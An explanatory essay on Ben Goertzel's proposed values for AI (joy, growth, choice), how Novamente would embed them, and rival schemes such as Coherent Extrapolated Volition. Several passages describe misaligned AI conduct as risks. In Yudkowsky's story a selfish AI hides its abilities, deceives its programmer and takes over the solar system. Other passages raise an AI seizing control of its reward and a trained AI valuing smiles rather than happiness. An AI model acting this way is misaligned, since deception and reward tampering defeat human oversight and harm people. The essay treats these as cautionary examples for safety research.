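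Growth can also change a person beyond recognition. Goertzel imagined a "FutureBen" who has lived for billions of years, shed his human body and linked his life with a similar descendant of George W. Bush, until the two are hard to tell apart. He asked what difference it would make to such a being whether it had started out as Ben Goertzel or as one of his guinea pigs. Someone who changes that much may no longer be the same person, whereas a cosmos can keep growing even when most of its contents are replaced.

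Goertzel based his account of joy on the psychologist Paulhan, who about a century earlier had described happiness as the feeling of increasing order. Minds seek certain patterns in their experience, and when one appears, mind and experience unite. The order has to keep increasing because people soon get used to any pleasure. Most lottery winners are ecstatic for a while but no happier than others in the long run. Crack cocaine produces a brief rush of real unity, in Goertzel's view, but only by shutting down much of the mind. For a cosmos, joy means that patterns and minds keep joining into larger wholes. On this definition, the constant ecstasy that had troubled him in 2004 would soon stop being joy, because its order would not increase.

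Goertzel explained choice using Henrik Walter's book *The Neurophilosophy of Free Will*. Walter divided the ordinary idea of free will into three parts: a person could have acted otherwise, understands the reasons for the action, and is its origin. He argued that known physics and neuroscience rule out having all three in their strongest form, and proposed a weaker "natural autonomy". A person with natural autonomy might have acted differently in very similar circumstances, can make sense of the action, and identifies with it emotionally. Goertzel said that such people "own" their actions. Valuing choice in a cosmos means wanting the cosmos to contain individuals who decide.

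The good of the cosmos may differ from the good of an individual person. Goertzel admitted that he did not send even a tenth of his income to starving children in Africa. He attributed this partly to selfishness and partly to his belief that his inventions, writing and children's education were also very valuable, but he was "never quite sure" that it was right to value these above people's lives.

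### Freedom or choice?

Goertzel often wrote "freedom" where he had earlier written "choice". In October 2004 he named his values as "freedom, growth and joy" and said he had advocated them in a recent essay, evidently the one from February, which uses "choice". In The Hidden Pattern he used "freedom" in the first chapter and both words in the last. The blog version of the Cosmist Manifesto uses "freedom" in its definition of cosmism and "choice" in its list of values, on the same page. He never announced a change or defined the words separately, so he seems to have treated them as synonyms.

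In ordinary use, freedom usually means the absence of interference, or the range of options open to someone, while choice is the act of selecting among them. A prisoner who picks one of two meals makes a choice but has little freedom. Someone who could emigrate but never thinks about it has that freedom without making a choice about it. An AI that tried to increase choice might present people with constant decisions, while one that tried to protect freedom might leave them alone. Goertzel widened the difference in 2011 by describing choice as something that reduces the number of possibilities.

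### Growth and choice as opposite movements

Goertzel admitted in March 2011 that he had never had a "really crisp philosophical explanation" of why he valued these three things. Goertzel (2011), in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, offered a pair of definitions:

- Growth turns a present possibility into a future actuality.
- Choice turns a future possibility into a present actuality.

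His example was a plant. The seed already contains the plant's form as a possibility, which growth later makes actual. But many different plants could develop from the same seed, and its interaction with the environment settles which one does. This narrowing of many possible futures to one actual result is choice. Choice prunes the forms that growth multiplies. Without it, Goertzel wrote, growth could lead to an "undifferentiated flourishing of everything", with no interesting structures.

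The two definitions also clarify his earlier account. In 2006 he valued choice for the many possible futures that a deciding mind considers, and in 2011 he emphasized the one future left after the decision. A decision involves both, since a mind has to imagine alternatives before it can reject them.

Goertzel then asked whether the list needed a fourth value. Human free will, he wrote, is choice as it appears within a self, which might be a reason to value selves too. He thought the self was too specific and considered a more general value, "Reflection", the appearance of the whole within the part. When a reader asked how exact the reflection had to be, he answered that he meant a messy approximation. A human self is an imperfect model of the human being, and a person's image of that self is even less accurate.

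In the end, Goertzel left Reflection out because he thought growth would bring it about. He reasoned that growth eventually produces intelligence, and that an intelligence that models itself is good at further growth, so there would be no reason for selves to disappear as the universe grows. He had left compassion off the list in 2004 on similar grounds, and this argument has a similar weakness. It values selves only because they are useful for growth, so if minds without selves turned out to grow faster, it would give no reason to keep minds that have them.

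Goertzel gave no matching formula for joy. "Joy just is," he wrote, comparing it to what Buddhists call suchness, reality as it is before anyone describes it. He added a phrase about turning possibilities into actualities and actualities into possibilities, but this could describe almost any process and does not separate joy from growth or choice. His claim to have found what is fundamental explicitly covers only growth and choice, which he called "those two values".

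Goertzel's book from the previous year better explains why joy might resist definition. In it, he called pleasure and pain "Firsts", the American philosopher Charles Peirce's term for raw qualities of experience, considered apart from their relations to anything else. It is reasonable to say that the feel of joy cannot be broken down further. But pain is also a First and "just is" in the same sense, so this does not explain why joy is on the list and pain is not.

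Goertzel's two definitions show how growth and choice fit together more neatly than his 2004 essay did, but they do not show that either is good. A tumor realizes a possibility that was present in healthy cells, and a general who decides which city to bomb turns one of several possible futures into fact. Both satisfy the definitions as well as the plant does. Calling the tumor or the bombing bad requires another standard, such as the suffering they cause, but that brings in joy, the value Goertzel left unexplained. He called growth and choice fundamental because they concern possibility and actuality in general, beyond human psychology. That may make them important for describing the world, but being present everywhere does not make a process worth promoting.

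The plant example also weakens the protection that choice was supposed to give individual minds. In the book, choice was the only one of the three values that required such minds. Goertzel's 2011 definition still refers to the perspective of a "choosing mind", but no mind decides how the plant will grow. If the effects of soil and weather count as choice, a universe could have a great deal of choice even if no one in it chose anything.

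### Harmony with the universe

Goertzel's earlier attempt to ground these values, in the February 2004 essay, began with the universe's own tendencies. He credited Jef Allbright of the SL4 list with observing that the universe itself grows. New patterns give rise to more new patterns, so the process tends to continue. Goertzel thought much the same of the other two values, choice and joy. Strong-willed creatures evolved from weaker-willed ones, survived because of their strong wills and produced more of their kind. If humans are capable of deeper joy than trilobites or pigs, evolution has moved toward joy as well.

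He concluded from this that, all else equal, an ethical principle is better if it is more in harmony with the nature of the universe, meaning with the attractors that guide how the universe changes. He faulted Friendly AI by this rule, because trying to preserve humane values at all costs seemed to him to contradict a basic feature of the universe, that the old gives way to the new when its time has come.

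Goertzel anticipated the obvious reply that all technology defies nature. He saw "a certain quixotic nobility" in ethics that contradict nature, but he found a deeper beauty in breaking with local patterns while following global ones. Modern technology, for example, may violate biological nature, but it continues the same general process that produced living things from the chemicals of the early Earth.

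The rule is flawed because the universe's tendencies aren't necessarily good. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem and usually trace it to Hume, who observed that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Stars burn out, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Animals evolved to feel agony as well as joy, and evolution produced parasites as well as music. If a principle is better because it is in harmony with such tendencies, the same reasoning should also favor suffering and decay.

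Goertzel's attitude to death illustrates the problem. The death of an old man is a clear example of the rule that the old gives way to the new, yet in his dedication to Turchin, Goertzel called the death of great minds one of the "absurd horrors" that cosmism hopes to abolish. He could say that death is a local pattern and growth a global one. But someone else could look at the same universe, decide that decay is the global pattern and growth a temporary exception, and arrive at the opposite ethics. Goertzel noted that different universal attractors might contradict each other, and he did not know what would decide between them.

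His October 2004 account of compassion can also be read in two ways. It relies on "continuous pattern-sympathy", his term for the idea that patterns tend to persist and that those which do well in the short term generally last. He regarded natural selection as an example and summed it up as "long-term survival of the short-term survivors". He argued that compassion spreads in this way because compassionate creatures reward one another. But he observed that a compassionate creature in "a community of nasty bastards" will probably fare badly, so the same tendency also preserves cruelty where cruelty is common.

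In the same October essay Goertzel separated description from prescription, a distinction he kept in The Hidden Pattern. He wrote in the book that ethics consists mainly of commands, not statements. He called the "universal ethics" he found in nature somewhat "cold and impersonal", and said a person has to add a value system to get any guidance from it. He also wrote that choice and freedom are "not really universe-level properties" but belong to particular systems such as human minds. This takes back part of his February argument, which presented the voluntary element of his principle as harmonious with the universe too.

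Goertzel never offered the harmony rule as a proof, and that is its best defense. The words "all else equal" make it a way to choose between principles that are otherwise equally acceptable. A preference for harmony could also be one of the nonrational premises that he thinks ethics has to start from. The rule then involves no faulty step from "is" to "ought", but someone who doesn't share the preference has no reason to adopt the rule. Goertzel also argued, more practically, that principles in harmony with the universe will be accepted more widely and for longer. But this only predicts which values will last, and bad values might last as long as good ones.

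### The Mickey Mouse goal

Goertzel returned to the idea in January 2012, in a written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. The definition doesn't address whether a goal is worth having, so a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could count as highly intelligent. He found the definition useful in his engineering work but felt it missed something. He wrote that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

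Muehlhauser did not know what this was supposed to mean. He agreed that the goal was stupid by Goertzel's standards, but said that a machine whose goals called for such images would be acting intelligently when it made them. Goertzel at first declined to explain, saying it would take them too far off topic. Some readers were harsher. One wondered whether the phrase meant anything, complained that Goertzel's intuitions were not precise enough even to be wrong, and accused him of assuming that any intelligent being would avoid a goal that seems stupid.

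In March Goertzel gave a fuller answer. He thought that if people built a highly intelligent system, let it interact flexibly with the universe, and allowed it to change its highest goals in light of experience, it would be very unlikely to end up wanting to fill the universe with Mickey Mouse images. This was roughly what he meant by calling the goal out of harmony. He suggested that because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, a real mind would rely partly on processes outside its deliberate control, and these might gradually draw it away from some goals and toward others. He called this a first rough attempt and conceded that he had no rigorous argument for it.

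By this answer, a goal is out of harmony with the cosmos if minds free to revise their goals rarely settle on it, which experiments with such minds could in principle test. But the answer doesn't show that a goal in harmony with the cosmos is good, because minds might settle on one that is terrible for everyone else. Goertzel had suggested in 2001 that AIs might drift into indifference to humans. If they did, indifference would be in harmony with the cosmos by his 2012 account, and people who still thought it wrong would need a different reason for objecting.

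## How the values were to be built into an AI

If AIs could drift into indifference, their builders had good reason to give them better values from the start. In the February 2004 essay, Goertzel planned for programmers to teach an AI its ethics explicitly. They would also design its cognitive architecture, the arrangement of its basic mental processes, so that obeying any other principle would seem "profoundly unnatural" to it.

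Goertzel thought teaching the values would be relatively straightforward. The programmers would write some principles into the code and then bring up their "baby AI" much as parents bring up a child, setting an example and scolding it when it did badly. Unlike parents, they would also spend much of their time studying and changing the inside of its mind. Goertzel did not think a beginner could learn from abstractions alone, so the lessons would have to include at least one specific ethical system.

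The architectural part was more unusual. It grew out of Goertzel's design for Novamente, which he had described two years earlier.

### The PleasureNode

In 2002, Goertzel considered three ways an AGI might arise. A digital copy of a human brain would start out with human values, including the aggressive and selfish ones. Programs that evolved in a simulated world might become selfish too, but a human or a simple AI could favor the compassionate ones when choosing which reproduced. Goertzel concentrated on the third way, engineering, because he was building an AGI himself and expected this approach to succeed first. He wanted to wire general values into the machine and teach it narrower ones, in line with his theory that minds are organized with abstract concepts at the top.

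Novamente stored its knowledge as a network of nodes and links. One of these, the PleasureNode, worked roughly like the signals that carry pleasure in a human brain, and the system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. Because the activities that bring the most pleasure now may not bring the most in the long run, the system would have to invent more complicated subgoals, many with no obvious connection to pleasure. Goertzel distinguished this pleasure from the system's happiness, a complex pattern of activity across the whole mind that would often involve the PleasureNode.

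Three things satisfied the node: creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old patterns that had been valuable to the system. Goertzel called such values "Easy" because a program can use mathematics alone to measure how well it is fulfilling them. He thought an AI's own health was also fairly simple to define, and his team had decided to include it as a goal because of experiments with early prototypes. A prototype had to immediately treat running out of memory as bad, without first working out that this would eventually harm other beings.

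"Hard" values included preserving life and making other beings happy. A newborn AI would have no concept of life or happiness, and Goertzel thought both were too subtle to write into a program. His team could not program Novamente to feel pleasure when the people around it were happy, because it could not recognize a happy person. Humans are born with much of what this recognition requires, such as brain circuits specialized for recognizing faces.

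One solution was to wait until the AI had formed its own concept of human happiness and then link that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread most concepts over many nodes and links, so programmers would struggle to find the right ones, and adding the link could change the concept. Goertzel preferred training, in which teachers would directly and repeatedly increase the AI's pleasure when it was near living things or happy people. The AI would need sight and hearing good enough to pick up the relevant cues. Novamente had neither, and Goertzel had put off that work for at least a couple of years. He warned that an AI without such abilities might become superhuman at mathematics or analyzing weather data but never learn to tell whether a person was happy.

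Sutton, who had commented on the 2002 essay, wanted stricter conditions. He thought nobody should release an AGI until its builders knew how to hard-wire the most important values, including the Hard ones. He suggested giving the AI built-in help in recognizing a few early examples of life or happiness, so that it could learn to recognize more from experience. Even if the AI later deleted this wiring, the effects on its early learning might last.

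Happiness is one of the three values in Goertzel's later principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, but he had classified the happiness of others as Hard, so programmers cannot simply wire it in. The PleasureNode supplies only the AI's own pleasure. Choice seems no easier, since an AI would have to recognize when another being had made a decision and what the decision was. Growth is the only one of the three with a ready measure, but that measure covered only patterns in Novamente's own mind, whereas the principle concerns patterns throughout the universe.

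Training has its own difficulties. Bill Hibbard, who wrote a book on superintelligent machines, had a similar plan in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what they had learned into more complex machines as innate values. Yudkowsky later criticized this plan in *Magical Categories*. A machine trained this way may learn to value the signs of happiness instead of happiness itself. If smiles bring it pleasure, it can get more pleasure by making people smile, whether or not they are happy. Goertzel's version adds another risk, because an AI that knew how its teachers controlled its pleasure could try to take over the controls.

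### Values in the workings of the mind

By 2004, Goertzel wanted to reward many of the processes that make up an AI's thinking, as well as the system as a whole. The process that creates new concepts, for example, would be rewarded for concepts that contained a lot of new pattern and were pleasant to think about. The process that draws conclusions would be rewarded for finding surprising relationships and relationships likely to accompany the system's happiness. He wrote that the principle would then be "woven all through the system's operations" instead of being placed artificially at the top.

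Suppose Novamente combines its concepts of a river and of road traffic into a new concept, flow through a narrow channel. The program compares this with its existing concepts and finds a pattern that none of them contained, which is that water and cars both back up behind a narrow point. This earns a reward for growth. The program also checks whether thinking about the new concept tends to produce good feelings in the system, and if so, adds a reward for joy. Over time, the rewards should lead the system to create more concepts of this kind.

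Neither reward depends on what happens to the drivers, so the concept would score just as well if nobody used it to relieve a traffic jam. An idea for a new kind of fraud could score as highly. The reward for joy may also add less than it appears to. If the PleasureNode still worked as it had in 2002, new patterns were one source of the system's pleasure, so rewarding pleasant ideas would partly reward novelty a second time.

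Goertzel thought Novamente's architecture embedded the value of choice, rather than merely imposing ideas about choice on the AI. The design was a network of semi-autonomous units, each containing a population of software agents that carried out mental processes and shared a store of knowledge. The agents made their own choices within limits set by the whole system.

A mind's internal organization does not determine how it treats others. A company can let its departments make their own decisions and still cheat its customers, and a scientist can delight in discoveries without caring whether those discoveries hurt people. Novamente's agents were also free only within limits that served the whole system. An AI that treated people the same way would let them choose only as long as their choices suited its purposes.

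Goertzel did not expect the architecture alone to produce these values. Novamente could also have joy, growth and choice as explicit goals, and its teachers would explain what these meant for other beings. An AI with some joy of its own might find those lessons easier to understand. But concern for others would still have to come from the explicit goals and the teaching, so the difficulty of the Hard values remains.

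### Why not "be nice to humans"?

Goertzel thought it "almost absurd" to try to build a cognitive architecture with "Be nice to humans" implicit in its logic. The traffic example suggests that this is because most small steps in thinking have no effect on people, so a rule about kindness would give a program no way to judge them. A program can, however, measure how much new pattern any new concept contains, whether the concept concerns roads, prime numbers or distant stars.

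Novamente could still have kindness to humans as a goal. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, described a "MaximizeFriendliness" node, based on Yudkowsky's idea, and explained how to make it dominate the others. Programmers would constantly feed activation to the node and encourage the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness. His 2004 claim was therefore only that kindness to humans could not be part of every small step of an AI's thinking, although it could direct that thinking. This counts against kindness only if values that are part of every step have more influence on what an AI finally does. Goertzel believed that they do, but he had not tested it.

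Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, doubted that abstract values were easier for an AI to hold. He argued that goals usually concern things at a middle level of abstraction, which a mind can picture and knows how to handle. A chair, for example, is easier to picture than furniture in general. He thought much of what Friendliness requires was already at this level, or would reach it as the AI developed. Very abstract goals could work too, but programmers would have to connect them to concrete things the AI could perceive, and give it feedback, if only by pressing a yes or no button. Joy and choice need the same support, because the words can mean little to an AI until it has met particular people who are happy or who have made a decision.

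### The Universal Mind Simulator

An AI meant to spread joy and choice through the universe needs to know what other minds are like. Goertzel therefore proposed a Universal Mind Simulator, an AI with sub-units that study other minds and simulate what they do. He described it in a separate essay, listed among his *Essays* as "a Possible Path to Stably Benevolent Superhuman AI". He believed this structure would itself orient the AI toward respecting all minds. He called the idea "AI Buddha" and found it more appealing than an AI ruler devoted to stability, though riskier.

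The simulator would supply some of what the PleasureNode lacked. An AI with a good model of a person could predict whether an action would make that person happy or override something the person had chosen. But the same model could also help the AI deceive that person. Respecting other minds requires treating their wishes as reasons to act, and an AI could simulate those wishes without doing so. The simulator was still a proposal in 2004, and Goertzel wrote that Novamente could take this form if its architecture worked as he envisioned.

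### Can programmers learn as they go?

Goertzel hoped to learn much of what he did not know about AI morality by building AIs and seeing how they behaved. On an AGI email list, Yudkowsky objected that an AI might seem to learn morality well and still destroy humanity once it became superintelligent. He suggested a test using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Yudkowsky said that if Goertzel's strategy would lead AIXI to wipe out humanity and Goertzel failed to notice, Goertzel should admit he was not ready to build a superhuman AI, though he could continue working on Novamente.

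Goertzel replied that he was less certain of his approach than Yudkowsky supposed. He agreed that AI morality was a deep problem and that a systematic theory might prove necessary, but he was not sure anyone knew enough to write one yet, and he expected to learn more from experiments. He also said that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. He said he had no time that week to think hard about AIXI for the test, and that whatever he missed in a few spare moments revealed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better.

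Yudkowsky conceded the point about his published work and said his conclusion came from a large body of theory he had not written down. But he objected that Goertzel was relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a systematic theory, and that some mistakes produce no bad experiences until it is too late to correct them.

In his example, a programmer thinks that all morality is rational self-interest and that AIs can improve only at a steady rate. He builds a completely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation is in its interest, and punishes it when it misbehaves. While the AI depends on him, it cooperates, as his theory predicts. But to explain why cooperation benefits the AI, he also has to explain deception. Once the AI has become far more intelligent than he expects, it realizes that it would gain more by turning people into computer hardware than by trading with them. It hides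 its abilities and offers to design a better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with proteins, and a year later it has converted the whole solar system into hardware.

Yudkowsky's story exposes a weakness in learning from experiments, though it does not show how likely such a failure is. A well-taught AI and a calculating one may behave identically while both are weak and supervised. Goertzel planned to study the inside of the AI's mind, which could in principle reveal the difference. Yet he had written in 2002 that even the concept of human happiness would be hard to locate in Novamente, and a hidden intention is unlikely to be easier to find.

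### The revised method of 2012

Goertzel kept developing the teaching half of his plan. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel argued that an ethical AI should act on a logically coherent system of principles and encounter examples of those principles in its own experience. The fullest revision came in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). By then they were working on OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and use. They thought nobody could guarantee a Friendly AI, and aimed only to make one more likely.

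They divided ethical understanding into six abilities, each tied to a type of memory, and thought a mature mind should balance them all.

| Type of memory | Ethical ability | How OpenCog was to acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a situation by similar past ones | Feedback from a teacher on its choices in practice scenarios |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what others feel | Perception that brings another agent's emotional state to its attention |
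| Declarative | Reasoning about right and wrong | Programmed knowledge, and patterns drawn from past lessons |
| Procedural | Doing right by habit | Reuse of earlier behavior in similar situations |
| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | Habits of attention formed during teaching |
| Intentional | Managing its own goals | Explicit goals, and habitual patterns of activity |

Teachers would match their lessons to the AI's stage of development. For example, the AI would need to learn to share with its peers before it could benefit from a lecture on the nature of justice. Teachers would also have to follow their own principles in front of the AI and explain their praise and criticism. Goertzel and Pitt intended to begin with characters in a game world, with human players as the teachers.

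Goertzel and Pitt changed the architectural half of the proposal more. In 2004 Goertzel had contrasted spreading values throughout a mind with placing an ethical system at its top. He and Pitt now recommended explicit "top goals", from which the AI would derive its subgoals. They believed this would be safer than copying humans, whose goals are loose and changeable and who often abuse power. The top goals would govern a large share of the AI's activity, but not all of it, and one of them would be to understand the others better.

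Goertzel and Pitt described a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth while respecting human choice, whereas the 2004 principle had applied to the whole universe. They also suggested basing the top goals on the values of many people, gathered through online discussion, which would make those goals less dependent on Goertzel's own preferences.

Several other recommendations addressed the danger that an AI might change too fast for anyone to correct it. Goertzel and Pitt wanted early self-improvement to be slow, with people closely involved. Goertzel had written in 2002 that an AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness only through constant contact with friendly humans. He and Pitt also favored a community of AIs with similar ethics, which could restrain a member that went wrong. This would work better if the AIs could read one another's thoughts, but Psynese, OpenCog's planned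 translation system, did not yet exist. They urged researchers to develop ethical theory alongside working AIs, and to start soon, while slower computers still left time to learn from mistakes. This gave theory a larger role than Goertzel had given it in his argument with Yudkowsky, though he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how much it could settle in advance.

OpenCog's working goals were much simpler than any of these plans. The team took the motivation system for its virtual characters from the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. It gave a character needs such as energy, certainty and "affiliation". The need for certainty encouraged the character to explore, and the need for affiliation led it to seek the company and attention of others. Goertzel and Pitt said they were using these needs mainly to study how goals interact, and had not chosen them to promote friendliness. The need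 for certainty has something in common with growth, but affiliation has less in common with compassion, since a character could satisfy it by bothering others for attention.

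## Rival answers based on humane values, consent and caution

Programmers could use much of Goertzel's method to give an AI values other than joy, growth and choice. In his February 2004 essay, he compared Voluntary Joyous Growth with principles that rely on the best of human morality, on what minds agree to, or on caution about change. He preferred his own principle, but he later developed his own versions of two of the rivals: a method for deriving an AI's goals from humanity's, and a temporary machine guardian for the human race.

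### Humaneness

In August 2003 Yudkowsky argued on a futurist mailing list that "the important thing is not to be human but to be humane", in a passage that Goertzel quoted at length. He contrasted Hitler, a human monster, with Gandhi, whom people remember as remarkably humane. Human nature includes empathy and a sense of fairness but also tribalism, so preserving it unchanged would preserve the bad along with the good. By "humane" he meant what people, being human, wish they were. An AI that took this as its standard could improve on ordinary human conduct and still draw its values from humanity, and it would not depend on one thinker having picked the right list of values.

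Yudkowsky read a draft of Goertzel's essay and felt that the summary of his theory did not do it justice. Goertzel understood the theory better after they talked, but he was still not certain that he fully grasped it. He therefore criticized a stand-in that he called "Humane AI", and allowed that Friendly AI might have answers he had missed. A Humane AI would judge an ethical system by how good people, on average, would consider it after careful thought and discussion. (Yudkowsky denied that humaneness, as he meant it, was an ethical principle at all.)

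Goertzel first objected that humaneness may not be well defined, because the result could depend on the algorithm that combines people's wishes. For example, counting everyone equally might produce different values from giving more weight to strong feelings, and somebody would have to choose between them.

Goertzel's second objection was that humanity's near-consensus contains errors. He thought that most people regard belief in God as a good and important part of human nature, so it should count as humane. He saw valuable spiritual intuitions in the belief, but he thought nearly all ethical systems containing it had done great harm, and he felt a duty to keep it out of any AGI. He admitted that judging most of humanity to be wrong might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal", but pointed out that most people had once accepted slavery too.

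Goertzel considered defining humaneness as what people would wish to be if they were wiser. He objected that "wiser" requires a standard beyond anything people are or wish they were. He thought an AGI might lead humanity through the necessary discussion, but it would need its own starting goals. He asked whether an AGI that started from present human ethics would believe in God and reincarnation. He thought an AGI that started from Voluntary Joyous Growth was more likely to help people become wise and humane.

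Goertzel also thought a Humane AI would be redundant. If building one would make people happier, help them to grow and suit their choices, an AI that followed Voluntary Joyous Growth would build it anyway. A defender of humaneness can reply that a Humane AI would likewise adopt Voluntary Joyous Growth if people who had thought carefully would choose it. Neither argument gives a reason to start from one principle instead of the other.

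### Extrapolated volition

Three months later, Yudkowsky (2004) turned the wish to be humane into a procedure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

The procedure relies on a difference between what people decide and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

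To find a person's volition, the AI would model that person's mind and predict how it would develop under four changes:

- The person knows more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was.
- The person thinks faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- The person is closer to the person he or she wishes to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. It concludes that the murder is not part of his volition.
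- People have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to predict how they would influence one another as well.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep track of how much it could trust each prediction. He called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", as when a man would want a banana only if he didn't have one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to that person today.

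The AI would then look for agreement among people's wishes. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky began to doubt the voting rules before he finished the paper, because the need for compromise might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

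He considered replacement essential. The AI's first task was to find out what system humanity would want, which might be a different procedure, a constitution, or no such AI at all. He complained that everyone who thought about AI morality had a favorite set of "Four Great Moral Principles" and never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Voluntary Joyous Growth is open to the same complaint, since an AI that kept the principle through every change to itself would also keep any mistake in the principle.

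Yudkowsky explained his reasoning more simply in an online conversation that the SL4 member Metaqualia copied to the list that May. He argued that people do not know exactly what their goals are, so they cannot write them into an AI and can only direct it to whatever human minds contain. In a later paper with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) also recommended a system that discovers what people would want on reflection over one programmed with a particular moral theory.

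### Errors of fact and differences of value

Extrapolation answers Goertzel's second objection when the near-consensus rests on a factual mistake. The AI uses its own knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, to predict what people would want if they knew the same things, so it need not start out believing in God just because most people do. If God does not exist, it would predict what believers would want if they knew that. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. After he learns that such beings are a myth, he still wants to be free of hatred.

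Yudkowsky also proposed a way to decide who counts as wiser. The AI would take a person's present idea of wisdom, predict how the person would revise it with more knowledge and thought, and then repeat the process from the revised idea. The standard would come from the person at every step.

But some people may value faith for reasons that no fact would change, such as the humility or fellowship it brings. Extrapolation might then preserve their faith, and Goertzel would be disagreeing with humanity's values instead of correcting an error. Yudkowsky did not think a programmer was entitled to impose his own values in such a disagreement. He imagined careful and capable al-Qaeda programmers advising an atheist on how to build a superintelligence without ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so the best they could do is tell him to distrust his present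 self and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, hoping that everyone would come to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would give the al-Qaeda programmers the same advice, so he followed it himself. By this reasoning, Goertzel should not keep belief in God out of an AGI unless he would let a religious programmer put it in.

Goertzel's hope that a broad group would choose the guiding principle has a related difficulty, since many of its members would presumably hold the beliefs he considered delusions. (He was unsure about Bill Hibbard's preference for a democratic process.)

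Extrapolation could still go badly wrong. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 percent of people might turn out to care about kindness, and that the other 80 percent might agree to let anyone create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to block it in advance, because programmers who chose the outcome would be taking over the world. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no, so the programmers could cancel the project but not edit the result.

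Goertzel's first objection also still holds, because the choice of algorithm would affect everyone's future. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final systems, and he thought the programmers should have at least three tries at finding one that worked. He found such differences tolerable as long as each definition was an honest attempt to ask what humanity wants.

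### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Goertzel returned to the subject six years later in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), with a version of Yudkowsky's story about Fred that replaced the murder with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says she is smart and sexy. The AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother, that he hopes to outgrow lust, and that a future Fred would be disgusted by the match. It concludes he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that overruled him in this way, and supposed most people would feel the same.

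He also doubted the prediction itself. A person with inconsistent desires could develop into many different future selves, and the "average" future Fred would depend on how the AI averaged them. Even a correct prediction would deprive Fred of the chance to outgrow his own illusions, which is part of being human.

Yudkowsky's paper contains a partial reply. The AI would act only where many people's wishes agree, and billions of people are unlikely to share a strong view about Fred's wedding. Yudkowsky also hoped that humanity would want a few general background rules and leave individuals to run their own lives. But he left this restraint for the extrapolation to decide instead of writing it into the first version of the procedure, so Fred would have no guarantee of it.

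Goertzel's alternative uses "volition" in its ordinary sense, as what a person chooses. He called a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs", and kept the two together because people state their goals in terms that depend on what they believe. Coherent Aggregated Volition is a search for a single gobs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, which means that a short description can express it.
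- It is similar, on average, to the sets of goals and beliefs that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports the beliefs in it.

Suppose most people in a town want clean water and believe that a shrine keeps the well pure. The third criterion favors keeping that belief because so many people hold it, while the fourth favors dropping it. Whether the belief is kept depends on how much weight the programmers give each criterion.

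Goertzel preferred a direct search because of an experiment with a program that reasons about probabilities. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing them one at a time, he sometimes ended up very far from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. He suspected that Yudkowsky's method might drift in the same way, though he acknowledged the two processes were not exactly alike. He also thought his method was simple enough to try on basic software agents.

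The objections Goertzel had made to humaneness also apply to this proposal. Programmers must decide how to average, how to measure evidence and how to balance the criteria. In 2004 he had listed this kind of dependence on programmers as a difficulty, but now he called it "a feature not a bug", because thoughtful people could use the method to produce a whole family of goal systems and argue over them. He also conceded that the method would probably keep more of humanity's "bad" aspects than Yudkowsky's would. The evidence criterion might weaken a widespread delusion, but he did not want factual accuracy to override people's attitudes in every case. The method therefore protects an AI less against popular errors than extrapolation does.

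Goertzel thought that scanning everyone's brain might one day supply the data. A reader, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the scanners. Goertzel answered that an AGI with a general wish to please people could develop the scanners itself, and Tyler objected that this assumes the original problem has been solved. In 2012 Goertzel restated the idea as Coherent Blended Volition, a creative blend of different people's values. According to the entry of that name on LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI, he did so because readers confused aggregation with averaging.

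### Rules that minds will accept

Smigrodzki wanted a principle with no particular values in it. He proposed "Find rules that will be accepted" as the ethical counterpart to Popper's aim for science. The principle would appeal to anyone who doubts that a programmer should choose values for everybody, because people decide which rules count by accepting them.

Goertzel expanded this rule until, like his own, it included choice, happiness and growth. He reasoned that there must be minds that can accept or reject rules, so the first task is to create or maintain a community of them. If a mind is happy when it decides enough of its own destiny, then a community living under rules it has accepted will be happy. But minds also accept rules that are bad for them, out of ignorance or self-delusion, so the community should become steadily more intelligent, knowledgeable and self-aware.

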